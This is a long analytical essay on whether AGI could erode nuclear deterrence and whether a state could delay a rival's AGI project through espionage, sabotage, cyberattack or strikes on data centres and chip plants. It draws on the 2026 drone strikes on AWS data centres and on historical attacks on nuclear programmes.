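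Even a perfect missile shield would leave other ways to deliver nuclear weapons. A threatened state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's territory, perhaps hidden in drug shipments, or place them on the seabed. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defences. Submarines could move to large lakes, such as Superior or Baikal, beyond the reach of a hostile navy. These options would keep retaliation possible but create new dangers, since a government could more easily lose control of a bomb hidden abroad than of one in a silo. Some would also take years to prepare, and Pimpale expects the country with better AI to find ways to counter such measures faster than its rival could produce new ones.

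Fearon's other main argument is that nuclear weapons changed the kind of contest great powers fight. Before 1945, war between them resembled a wrestling match, in which size, strength and skill decided the outcome. Nuclear weapons let a state destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army, so an intense conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction. Each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear war, or by using a few nuclear weapons, and the side that cares more about the dispute may outbid a stronger opponent. AGI could make a country much stronger militarily without making it any more willing to lose its cities.

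### The limits of computation

The RAND analyst Edward Geist goes further in his 2023 book *Deterrence under uncertainty*. He argues that theoretical computer science gives reason to think no computer could provide the complete picture of an enemy's forces that a reliable disarming strike requires. Lin (2025) explains in a review of the book, *More Data Is Not the Answer*, that Geist has two separate reasons.

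The data may be wrong, because sensors fail and enemies plant false information. To decide which reports to ignore, an analyst needs a theory of which ones are unreliable, and cannot get that theory from more reports of uncertain quality.

The other reason is computational complexity, the study of how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size. Many different arrangements of an enemy's forces could produce the same sensor readings. If each of 20 radar contacts could be either a launcher or a decoy, there are about a million combinations, and with 100 contacts there are more than a million trillion trillion. Having many possibilities does not by itself make a problem hard, because a good method may skip most of them. But Geist argues that the computing required to combine the readings into one accurate picture grows faster than anyone could supply it, so a commander could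 not get the answer in time.

Lin accepts the mathematics but notes that real battlefields may be easier than the worst case it describes, and that a computer may quickly find an approximate answer when an exact one is out of reach. Neither point helps much if the attacker has to destroy every launcher, especially as the enemy would try to create the conditions that the attacker's algorithms handled worst. But an attacker with enough cheap missiles could partly make up for missing knowledge by striking launchers and decoys alike. Geist's argument is therefore strongest for submarines, which could be almost anywhere in an ocean, and weaker for trucks confined to a limited network of roads and shelters.

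AI would also help the side that was hiding its forces. Lin notes that a state knows its own forces better than an attacker does and can test countermeasures against simulated attacks. Geist imagines "fog-of-war machines", AI systems that would deceive an enemy's sensors and analysts. Karadeniz (2025), in *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, considers this one of Geist's most inventive ideas. Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026), a RAND team that includes Geist and Mueller, recommend that the American military look for ways to use AI for deception. Winter-Levy cites an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who went through many possible moves and countermoves and concluded that submarines would probably remain reliable for at least twenty years.

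### North Korea as a test case

North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population, 7 per cent of America's and 2 per cent of China's, and its economy is tiny compared with any of theirs. Fearon argues that before the nuclear age such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined great power, unless another great power protected it. Its nuclear weapons now make it quite secure against invasion, and the United States, despite having thousands more warheads, has not been able to make the Kim family give them up. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited leverage over anything Moscow considers vital.

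These cases support Fearon's claim that neither wealth nor better conventional forces are enough to overcome nuclear deterrence, but they do not settle what would happen with AGI. North Korea had avoided invasion for half a century before its first nuclear test in 2006. It was allied with China and could already bombard Seoul with conventional weapons, so the bomb cannot explain all of its security. Kim Jong Un also probably cares more about keeping power than any foreign government cares about removing him, which gives him an advantage in Fearon's auction. Two governments that each saw AGI as a matter of survival would be more evenly matched.

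The United States is already far ahead of North Korea in most military technology, so the example is stronger than the gap in wealth alone would suggest. But if AI brought a century of progress in a decade, the leader's advantage could exceed any that a nuclear power has yet faced.

More basically, a country can be safe from invasion and still be poor, isolated and unable to influence events abroad. A Chinese or American leader might see this as a defeat worth taking risks to avoid. Goldstein and Salib predict that if nuclear deterrence survives AGI, a United States that lost the race could still defend its own territory but could no longer police the world. Its rival could win proxy wars, and Washington could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. In the sabotage formula above, the loss L would then be large but well short of total, so a country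 behind in the race would accept less risk of escalation to prevent it than if it stood to lose everything.

### How long a lead would last

Pimpale estimates that once a country's lead in AI was large enough, it would need another two to five years to become capable of a disarming strike. He puts the current American lead over China at about seven months. On these figures, the lead would have to grow a good deal and then last for years.

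An intelligence explosion could widen the lead, and so could greater secrecy. Pimpale suspects that the leading companies have stayed close together largely because researchers take secrets with them when they change jobs, which governments might prevent once they treated those secrets as a matter of national security. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* treats the ease of catching up as one of several uncertainties about the contest. Another is whether AI reaches superintelligence or levels off for a time. Even a narrow lead could prove decisive if AI reaches superintelligence, but if it levels off, spreading the technology through the economy would matter more than being first.

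Catching up may be easier than making the original discovery. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, spy on the research, and rely on being better at applying the technology. A capable AI might also rediscover technical secrets without any spying. Pruet and colleagues point out that British intelligence invented public-key cryptography, a way to exchange secret messages without first sharing a key, and kept it private for years before it appeared in the open literature. A country that stole or reinvented an AI model would still need computers to run it. Pruet and colleagues consider it an open question whether ten times as much computing would let a country make discoveries at a decisively faster pace.

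Military organisations are often slow to absorb new technology. In the OpenAI paper, Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, compares them to a person who sits before a feast with his jaw wired shut. Mueller expects economies and armed forces to take more than a few years to adopt AGI widely after it arrives. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 100 articles from publications linked to the Chinese military and found concern about scarce data, inadequate algorithms, commanders who know little about AI, and new weaknesses that an enemy could exploit.

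Armed forces can adopt some uses of AI quickly. The American military used it to synthesise intelligence, prioritise targets and prepare strikes in its war with Iran, in which it hit more than 13,000 targets, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). These uses improved the planning of attacks with weapons the military already had. Scharre (2026) concluded from the same war that American technological dominance is waning, because smaller states and armed groups can now obtain drones and AI too.

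AI has advanced faster than some of these forecasts assumed. Pimpale expected AI systems to complete software tasks lasting several days in the early 2030s, but by late 2026 the strongest models often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have also made discoveries in mathematics, where a computer can often check the result. But engineers have to build a system for hunting submarines, launch it and test it at sea. Pimpale accepts that even an infinitely capable AI would eventually have to wait for people to carry out experiments.

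A lead in AI could therefore appear years before the weapons that would make it decisive. The rival might see those weapons coming, since 100,000 interceptors in orbit would be hard to hide. Pimpale suggests, however, that an attacker could disguise orbital weapons as data centres. Warning would give the rival time to strengthen its nuclear forces and to consider attacking the AI project. Pimpale thinks such an attack would have to happen early to work.

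### Decisive and marginal advantages

A lead over a nuclear power is decisive only if its holder can expect to escape almost all retaliation and is confident enough to act on that expectation. Even very large military improvements could fall short of this. Suppose that AI reduced the number of warheads that would survive a first strike from 100 to 10, and that missile defences had a 90 per cent chance of stopping each one. There would still be a 65 per cent chance that at least one got through, even if the defences worked as designed.

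The United States may have come close to such an advantage in the 1980s, but it did not attack. Pimpale writes that it could track almost all Soviet missile submarines, and that a secret 1983 study found that its new MX missile might, on generous assumptions, destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos. While the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, between 1945 and 1949, the Soviet Union still consolidated its control of Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. Weisiger doubts that even a new nuclear monopoly would let the country that held it win everyday international disputes.

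The same lead could be decisive against one nuclear power and marginal against another. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, so a breakthrough in detecting them could expose its whole arsenal to attack. China also has silos and mobile launchers, and its submarines generally stay close to home, where it can protect them more easily. Between the United States and China, a marginal advantage looks more likely than a decisive one for at least the next several years. For a lead to be decisive, several difficult technologies would have to work together at the first attempt, and the rival would have to fail to respond in time. An intelligence explosion would make this more plausible, mainly by leaving the rival less time to respond.

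A marginal advantage could still change the outcome of a crisis. In Fearon's auction, a government that expected to lose one city could outbid a rival that expected to lose fifty. The rival might have to give way on matters it could once have defended, even though nobody could safely invade it.

Partial gains could also make nuclear war more likely. Fearon thinks a premeditated first strike is improbable, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike first. A state that had lost confidence in its second strike might launch on the first warning of an attack, or give more officers the authority to fire. Goldstein and Salib describe a more extreme response, a "dead hand" that would launch the arsenal automatically unless someone cancelled the order at regular intervals. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*,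 judges that the less confidence nuclear states have in their second strike, the more likely they are to use AI in ways that could let a conflict escalate at machine speed.

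## Whether an attack could stop a rival's AGI project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that sabotaging a rival's AI project would be relatively easy, with either a covert cyberattack or missiles. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that mutual sabotage would work. A country would still know how to build AGI after an attack, so much of the dispute is about how long its project would take to recover.

### What a project depends on

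Companies train the most capable models, called frontier models, in data centres that hold tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. These sites are too big to hide and impossible to move, and one can use as much electricity as a city. Planning and building a new one and connecting it to the grid can take years. The chips may be the hardest part to replace, because only a few factories can make the best ones.

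The project's trained models are much harder to destroy. A model consists of weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fit on one ordinary hard drive. Developers also save copies during training, so after an interruption they may need to redo only the work done since the last copy. A project that kept copies in several distant places could expect its models to survive almost any attack, though each extra copy would give spies another chance to steal them.

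Relatively few people know how to build a frontier model, and a country that lost many of them would take years to train others. But these experts work for several competing companies and carry much of the know-how in their heads, so they could start again elsewhere if an attack destroyed their computers.

### Kinds of attack

Delaney's review for IAPS lists actions that China might take against an American project, from cyberattacks and covertly hired saboteurs to the assassination of researchers, conventional missile strikes and nuclear weapons. He thinks China is much less likely to choose the more severe ones. The table groups the non-nuclear options into broad classes and adds espionage. No attack on a frontier project has come to light, so the delays are rough judgements.

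| Action | Likely delay to the rival | Visibility | Risk of escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | None, but the thief may catch up | Low | Low |
| Covert sabotage | Weeks or months, longer if developers stop trusting their model | Low until the victim finds the cause | Moderate |
| Open cyberattack | Days to months | High | Moderate |
| Kinetic strike | Months for a few sites, perhaps years if it also cuts off the supply of chips | Unmistakable | High |

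Espionage could make an attack unnecessary. Delaney notes that if a country could keep stealing its rival's models well into an intelligence explosion, the rival might never gain a large lead. But China would have fewer computers than the United States to run the stolen models on.

A saboteur who wants to stay hidden can cause only a limited delay, because the damage has to be small enough to look like an accident or a fault, as it was when the Stuxnet software attacked Iran's nuclear programme. Loss of trust in the model could do more harm than the damage itself. IAPS raises the possibility that China could plant malicious code in an American training run, or merely announce that it had. The developers might then hesitate to use the model for military work. They could return to a copy saved before the tampering, but only if they knew when it had begun. The attacker might never learn whether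 the sabotage had worked.

Cyberattacks are the easiest form of open attack for governments to contemplate, because states already carry them out against each other. Stokes, who wrote the CNAS report, thinks that cyberattacks on AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", as quoted in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026). He also observes that conventional bombs could hit data centres. But a cyberattack tends to work only once, because the victim repairs the flaw and may disconnect its most important computers from outside networks.

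Missiles would do more lasting damage, but at far greater risk. The target's leaders could not tell whether a missile in flight carried a nuclear warhead, and they might have only minutes to guess. Delaney adds that AI infrastructure is so closely tied to a country's economy and armed forces that an attack on it could look more hostile than the attacker intended. He also reports the argument that a few nuclear detonations high above the United States could wreck the grid and electronics across much of the country, setting its AI back by years. Because this would be a nuclear attack on the whole country, the attacker would have to expect a nuclear reply.

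### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

The best evidence on how data centres withstand physical attack comes from the Persian Gulf. In early March 2026, a few days after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, Iranian drones damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm. AWS said that drones had "directly struck" two in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and that another had landed near a third in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). The strikes damaged buildings and cut off power. Water used to fight the fires caused further damage. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military. Reuters described the UAE strike as the first known case of military action disrupting a data centre run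 by a major American technology company, according to *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* (Nation Thailand).

The attacks forced the sites offline and disrupted banking and payments across the region, Kahn (2026) reported. Apps such as Careem and Talabat, which people in the Gulf use to order taxis and food, failed or slowed down. The apps were working again while AWS was still urging its customers to leave the region, according to EnterpriseAM, a business news service whose own website also went down. EnterpriseAM restored its website by moving to AWS computers elsewhere and recovering the missing data by hand from local copies.

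The damaged sites recovered much more slowly. AWS divides each region into zones, separate groups of data centres meant to keep working if another zone fails. On 3 March two of the three UAE zones were still "significantly impaired" (Insurance Journal, 2026), and AWS expected recovery "to be prolonged" (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again later that month. On 30 April Amazon said that restoring operations in the two countries would take several months (Arab News, *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*).

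Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026) reported that AWS announced on 15 September that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones, though it was still working on the other two UAE sites. Most customers in the UAE region had already resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reported that the damage in Bahrain had spread across several zones and exceeded what AWS had designed its multi-zone services to withstand. AWS said it was replacing the damaged infrastructure and would report on progress "in the coming months", Haranas wrote.

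Drones thus put large commercial data centres out of action for more than six months, but many of the services that ran on them recovered far sooner. A frontier project would probably fare worse than Amazon's customers. Copies of its models would survive, as the customers' copies did, but it would have trouble finding another place to train new ones. AWS had room elsewhere for a bank or a food-delivery app because the six zones in Bahrain and the UAE are less than 5 per cent of the 123 it operates worldwide, but no company keeps a spare frontier training site. Justin Copie, the head of a firm that works with AWS, told Haranas that computing capacity is scarce even in normal times.

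In other ways, the Gulf sites were easier targets than a frontier project would be. They were close to Iran, whereas many of the largest American and Chinese sites are far inland. Iran was also already at war with the United States, so we can infer little from its attacks about how the US government would respond to a strike on an American data centre in peacetime. The attacks also did not slow Amazon's expansion, for which it has committed $220 billion this year.

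### How fast a project could rebuild

The scale of investment in computing is the main reason to think that an attack on data centres would delay a project only briefly. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that the biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or 2 per cent of the country's economic output. Amazon's investments in Louisiana this year come to about $18 billion, less than ten days of that spending. Replacing a destroyed site would take longer than ten days, but other sites would already be under construction, and the project could move into them as they opened.

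A government could also take computers from companies that were using them for other work. Suppose the leading project has a quarter of its country's AI computing, and an attack destroys 70 per cent of that country's AI computing. If the government gave the project 90 per cent of what was left, it would have 27 per cent of the original total, slightly more than before. This would hurt other businesses, and the public might object, but an attack on the homeland would make objections easier to overcome.

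Dispersing and hardening a project would make an attack less effective. A company can split a training run among several sites, though sending large amounts of data between them tends to make training slower or less efficient. It can also build underground. The UAE is considering underground data centres after the Iranian strikes, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. IAPS points out that protecting a project would take effort, money and time, and that China might catch up in that time. A rival could also see the digging and decide to attack before it was finished.

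In the IAPS review, Delaney estimates the probability of each step in this sequence. He thinks it about 70 per cent likely that China would expect to be almost powerless if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he sees a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, which implies a 42 per cent chance of such a delay overall. His headline figure is 25 per cent because it covers only delays that the United States accepts, and he puts the chance that it would back down rather than risk a world war at 60 per cent. These are one analyst's guesses, but they show that someone can take sabotage seriously and still think it will probably fail.

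### Whether AI would help the attacker or the defender

AI can help an intruder find flaws in a company's software, and one flaw may be enough for a cyberattack. It can also help the company find and fix those flaws first. The leading project would normally have the better AI for this, but a rival might have stolen a copy. A data centre also runs software and equipment from many suppliers, some of whom will be slow to fix flaws. AI may therefore favour the attacker at first and the defender later, once companies have had time to fix or replace old systems.

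Physical attack looks harder to defend against. Fearon's guess that AGI would favour defenders rests on the difficulty of crossing open ground under fire. A data centre can't move or take cover as soldiers can, and in Bahrain a near miss was enough to damage one. AI could make drones cheaper and let them steer themselves, without a radio link that the defender could jam. It could also improve the weapons that shoot drones down, but the defender would have to protect many sites and the attacker could choose which to attack.

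AI might help the defender most after the attack. If AI systems were doing much of the research, they could keep looking for ways to train models with less computing power. A project that had lost half its computers could make up for the loss by doubling the efficiency of its training methods, which might not take long during an intelligence explosion.

### Taiwan's chip plants

An attack on the supply of chips would have a longer-lasting effect. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's, and most of its best plants are in Taiwan, within range of Chinese missiles. New plants take years to build and need machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. TSMC's plant in Arizona could not make up for the loss of those in Taiwan.

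A simple calculation shows how attacks on chip plants and on data centres differ. Suppose that a country's stock of AI computing triples every year and that the AGI project can use all of it. The attack on data centres destroys 90 per cent of the existing computers but does not slow the delivery of new chips. The attack on chip plants stops new chips from arriving for two years, after which deliveries resume where they left off. The table shows how long each attack would delay a project that needs three times the present stock, which it would otherwise have in a year, and one that already has all the computing it needs.

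| Attack | Delay if the project needs three times the present stock | Delay if the project already has enough |
|---|---|---|
| Destroys 90% of existing computers | 3 months | 7 months |
| Stops new chips for two years | 24 months | None |
| Does both | 27 months | 31 months |

Destroying nine-tenths of a country's AI computers does little by itself to delay an AGI project, because replacements arrive quickly. Cutting off the supply of chips delays the project a great deal, but only if it happens before the project has enough of them. These estimates don't account for better training methods, which would shorten all the delays, or for repeated attacks on new data centres, which would lengthen them.

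Taiwan is a weak point for both countries, though not equally. American companies depend heavily on TSMC. China has also used TSMC's chips, and losing the plants would badly damage Chinese industries well beyond AI. But American export controls already deny China the best AI chips, and if China succeeds in building its own chip industry, it will have less to lose if the Taiwanese plants are destroyed. If China captured the plants intact, the United States would have a reason to disable them.

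A blockade or invasion of Taiwan that had nothing to do with AGI could also stop the plants from working. Delaney suggests in the IAPS review that once fighting had broken out over Taiwan, further attacks on AI sites in the United States would seem less outlandish.

### The value of a delay

The value of a delay depends on what the attacker can do with it. If the United States is about seven months ahead, as Pimpale estimates, delaying the American project by seven months would let China catch up, provided China's own project continued undisturbed. The United States would be unlikely to allow that. If it struck back and delayed the Chinese project by the same amount, China would have risked war and still be seven months behind.

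A delay of several years would be useful even to a country that could not catch up. That country could use the time to build more mobile missiles, move its command systems off vulnerable networks, or negotiate limits on AI while both sides still had something to offer. Little of this can be done in six months. If each attack gained only six months, a government would need ten successful attacks to gain five years. Each attack would add to the risk of escalation, and the rival would learn from the earlier attacks how to defend against later ones.

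A delay of months would matter more during an intelligence explosion, when a short lead could be worth years of ordinary progress. A government that was behind might then accept risks for a short delay that it would refuse today. But by then the rival would probably have most of the chips it needed, so attacking the plants in Taiwan would come too late to help much. The attacker would instead have to strike many data centres in a nuclear-armed country. To delay the rival by years by attacking the chip plants, it would have to act much earlier, with far less evidence that AGI was coming.

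## What states did when a rival neared the bomb

Since the 1940s many governments have watched a rival approach a nuclear weapon and had to choose between attacking and waiting. A few attacked, but more drew up plans, weighed the likely consequences and let the rival go ahead. None of these cases closely matches a race to AGI between two nuclear powers, so the governments' reasons are better evidence than how many chose each course.

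### The American debate over the Soviet Union

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs until the first Soviet test in August 1949, and for years afterwards it had far more of them than the Soviet Union. But the lead would lose much of its value once Soviet bombers could destroy American cities. The historian Marc Trachtenberg calls the lead a "wasting asset" in his essay on the years 1949 to 1954, and he found that talk of preventive war was surprisingly common in Washington.

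The idea of striking first had spread among air planners soon after 1945. The military historian Gentile writes that their leaders were often cryptic about it because it offended a powerful American ideal. The government disowned officials who were blunter. In 1950 it repudiated a speech in which the Navy Secretary, Francis Matthews, proposed starting a war "to compel cooperation for peace". The air force suspended the head of its war college, General Orvil Anderson, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week.

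That April a secret policy paper, NSC-68, had warned of a "disastrous situation" that might arise in 1954 as the Soviet nuclear arsenal grew, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War*. NSC-68 called for rearmament rather than attack. Trachtenberg (1999), in *Making Grand Strategy*, stresses how aggressive this plan still was, since it would make the United States strong enough to force the Soviet Union back without fighting. Rearmament took two years to change the military balance, and by then President Truman was about to leave office. His successor, Dwight Eisenhower, asked in a 1953 memo whether the country's duty to future generations might require it to start a war at the best moment. By the end of 1954 his administration had settled for an essentially defensive strategy.

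Apart from the moral objection, a preventive war looked unlikely to succeed. In 1949 an American military committee estimated that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities might kill 2.7 million people without making the Soviet Union surrender. The Soviet army could meanwhile have overrun Western Europe. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study led by Karl Mueller, finds that American leaders expected an attack on the Soviet Union or China to achieve little unless they were willing to conquer, occupy and remake the country.

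The United States had a monopoly on the bomb and did not go to war to keep it. This seems to count against Burdette and Demelash's view that a state is more likely to fight to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. But the United States had very few bombs in the first years, and it thought it had more time. In mid-1949, weeks before the first Soviet test, the CIA considered mid-1953 the most probable date for it.

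### American plans against China

One of President Kennedy's advisers recalled that Kennedy expected a Chinese nuclear test to be the worst event of the 1960s. State Department analysts feared that a test would lead China's neighbours to accommodate Beijing and loosen their ties with Washington. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified records to show that Kennedy's government did much more than talk about stopping the test.

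In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed ways to coerce China, including sabotage, a naval blockade, conventional air attacks and a tactical nuclear strike on a single target. They doubted that overt force was realistic, but thought Soviet cooperation could determine whether the conflict escalated or China quickly backed down. Kennedy therefore told his envoy Averell Harriman to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested and predicted that the bomb would make China more restrained. In September Kennedy discussed a commando raid with Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's ruler, and asked whether planes carrying 300 to 500 men could reach a site as remote as Baotou, in Inner Mongolia, without being shot down.

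Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, was the first in the civilian government to analyse in detail what a Chinese bomb would change and what an attack would achieve. He concluded in 1963 that the bomb would not alter the balance of power in Asia, since the United States could strike China but China could not strike American territory. In April 1964 he estimated that an attack would delay the programme by perhaps four or five years. It might miss sites that American intelligence had not found, and China would probably rebuild underground and might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. But Johnson saw a large advantage in removing India's immediate reason to build a bomb. George Rathjens, an arms control official, later objected that Johnson had understated the threat, because losing two or three of its biggest cities would hurt the United States much more than the same loss would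 hurt China.

On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson approved his advisers' recommendation to let China's nuclear test happen rather than take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". They left open the options of attacking if war broke out for some other reason and of acting jointly with the Soviet Union. Ten days later the Soviet ambassador showed no interest in a joint operation. Burr and Richelson think Johnson mainly wanted to avoid any war with China, though he was also running as the peace candidate in an election only weeks away.

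China tested its bomb on 16 October. American intelligence had assumed that the first device would use plutonium from a reactor at Baotou, but it used enriched uranium. A plant at Lanzhou had been producing the uranium since January, although Robert Johnson's study described the plant as unfinished and perhaps impossible to finish. The day before the explosion, CIA scientists wrote that a test could come at any time and would happen within six to eight months. If commandos had destroyed the supposed reactor at Baotou, they might have left the uranium for the first bomb untouched.

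Burr and Richelson judge that an attack would have done far more harm than good. China did not turn on its neighbours, and President Nixon later treated its nuclear potential as a reason for better relations. But the worry about India proved sound. India had lost a border war to China in 1962, and it tested a nuclear device in 1974.

### Soviet threats to China in 1969

By 1969 China had tested a hydrogen bomb as well, although none of its missiles could reach Moscow. Soviet and Chinese troops fought over a river island that March, and in August the Soviet Union threatened to attack China's nuclear sites. A Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would respond to such an attack. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts this as a case in which Moscow seriously considered an attack, but Burr and Richelson leave open whether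 Moscow meant the threat.

The Soviet Union did not attack, and in October China agreed to talks about the border. The threat may have helped to bring about the talks, but China kept building nuclear weapons. Its fear of the Soviet Union also gave it a reason to seek better relations with the United States. The episode is a rare case of one nuclear power threatening another's weapons programme.

### Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria

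Iraq had fought Israel in 1948 and 1973, and Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that a few Iraqi nuclear bombs could bring another Holocaust. Israel tried diplomatic pressure before attacking Iraq's Osirak reactor, according to HNN's *Israel's Attack on Osiraq*. In 1977 it also proposed joint strikes to Iran, which declined. After Iraq invaded Iran in 1980, Iranian planes bombed the reactor but only slightly damaged it. Israeli aircraft destroyed it in June 1981, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

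The reactor was an easy target because the programme depended on a single site, so Israel needed one raid rather than a war. RAND reports that Begin expected Israel to have to attack again within years but thought the delay was worth it.

The usual view is that Israel's 1981 raid on the Osiraq reactor may have kept Iraq from having a bomb by the 1991 Gulf War. Reiter doubts this in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, partly because the reactor was poorly equipped to make plutonium. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* draws on new Iraqi sources and finds that the raid triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq to use a slower and more difficult method. Ten years later, Iraq was nonetheless on the threshold of a nuclear weapon.

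Much of this dispute is about what Iraq would have done if Israel had left the reactor alone. The raid probably delayed Saddam Hussein if he was going to seek a bomb anyway, but it may have persuaded him to seek one if he was still undecided. Either way, the attack made the programme harder to detect, because Iraq rebuilt it in secret at several sites. During the Gulf War, American planes missed some nuclear facilities because the United States didn't know they existed. It learned how far the programme had come only when inspectors entered Iraq after the war.

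Israel's attack on a Syrian reactor in September 2007 had fewer complications. The reactor, at al-Kibar, was built with North Korean help and was not yet operating. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert first asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the air force could do it easily, but he refused because he expected "severe blowback" from bombing a sovereign country without warning. Israel then carried out the strike itself. Syria did not retaliate, and it bulldozed the site to keep inspectors from learning more about the reactor. Few leaders condemned the raid, according to Fuhrmann.

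Chellaney (2025), in *Israel’s preemptive war could finally push Iran to go nuclear*, says that the attack delayed Syria's nuclear ambitions without eliminating them. But Syria is not known to have built another reactor, and the civil war that began in 2011 would have made that difficult. This attack has the strongest case for having worked of any on a nuclear programme, but its target was a weak country that had one vital site and was not close to having a bomb.

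### Sabotage and bombing in Iran

Iran's programme was larger and more dispersed, and its enemies attacked it repeatedly. Stuxnet, malware generally attributed to the United States and Israel, made centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant spin at damaging speeds while showing their operators normal readings. Around the end of 2009 Iran took about 1,000 of its nearly 9,000 centrifuges out of service. David Albright and colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security thought Stuxnet was the likely cause.

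David Sanger reported in the New York Times that American officials privately estimated the sabotage had delayed Iran by 18 months to two years. Sceptics pointed out that Iran's output of enriched uranium continued to grow in 2010. By late 2013 Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges. It removed most of them under a 2015 agreement, which the United States left in 2018. The sabotage had at best gained some time for diplomacy, but it avoided a war, and Iran did not treat it as the start of one.

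In June 2025 Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites and killed several of its leading nuclear scientists. Iran had no bomb, and the purpose of the attack was to keep it from getting one, though the Israeli government called the attack pre-emptive. The United States joined nine days later and dropped fourteen of its largest conventional bombs on Natanz and the underground plant at Fordow. President Trump said the attack had "obliterated" the sites. A preliminary American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear program at a few months, and the Pentagon later said it was up to two years.

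These estimates differed so much partly because nobody outside Iran could inspect the sites. Before the attack, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Afterwards, international inspectors could not establish what had happened to it. The uranium was harder to destroy than buildings and centrifuges because it might fit into a few vehicles.

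Chellaney argued during the fighting that Israel's attempt to protect its nuclear monopoly might have made an Iranian bomb inevitable. Iran is not known to have built one since, but the two attackers went to war with it again at the end of February 2026, eight months after the ceasefire, citing its nuclear programme as one reason. An attack that delays a programme only briefly can thus commit the attacker to further attacks. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that air strikes may also drive a programme underground and give the attacker a false sense of security.

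### Which programmes states attacked

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected data on every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. A list of bombings alone would leave out most of the governments that considered attacking and held back. In his own survey, which continues past 2000, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen times that someone targeted nuclear facilities or materials in a country without nuclear weapons. The table lists the main cases from his survey by target.

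| Target | Attacks, plans and proposals up to 2007 | Did the target get the bomb? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany (plant in occupied Norway) | Allies attacked, 1942–1944 | No |
| Iraq | Iran attacked in 1980, Israel in 1981, the United States in 1991 and 1993, the United States and Britain in 1998 | No |
| Iran | Iraq attacked the unfinished Bushehr power plant several times from 1984 | Not known to have one |
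| Syria | Israel attacked, 2007 | No |
| Soviet Union | Some American officials called for an attack, 1950s | Already had it |
| China | The United States considered an attack in 1963–1964, the Soviet Union in 1969 | Yes, 1964 |
| Israel | Egypt planned an attack in 1967, Libya sought one after 1981, Iraqi missiles missed in 1991 | Yes |
| South Africa | The Soviet Union proposed a joint attack, 1970s | Yes, later gave it up |
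| India | Pakistan considered an attack, 1984 | Yes |
| Pakistan | India considered an attack several times, 1982–1987 | Yes |
| North Korea | South Korea considered an attack in 1991, the United States in 1994 | Yes |

None of the four countries whose facilities attackers hit is known to have built a bomb, and all seven others built one. The attacks don't explain the whole difference. Germany also lost a world war, and Iraq lost the Gulf War and then had to admit inspectors. Attackers also chose programmes they could reach and damage at acceptable risk, and such programmes were probably less likely to succeed anyway.

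Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states were more likely to attack, or consider attacking, when they thought the other country might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways, and that they would then accept serious consequences. The results did not support others' argument that fear of retaliation or international condemnation held states back. Fuhrmann names two main signs that another country is a threat. One is a history of violent conflict between the two countries, which helps to explain why Israel bombed Iraq's reactor but left Algeria's nuclear plants alone. The other is an authoritarian government in the target country. On the list of strikes, every target without nuclear weapons was undemocratic. Fox and colleagues re-ran the analysis in 2020 and reproduced Fuhrmann and Kreps's result for violent conflict.

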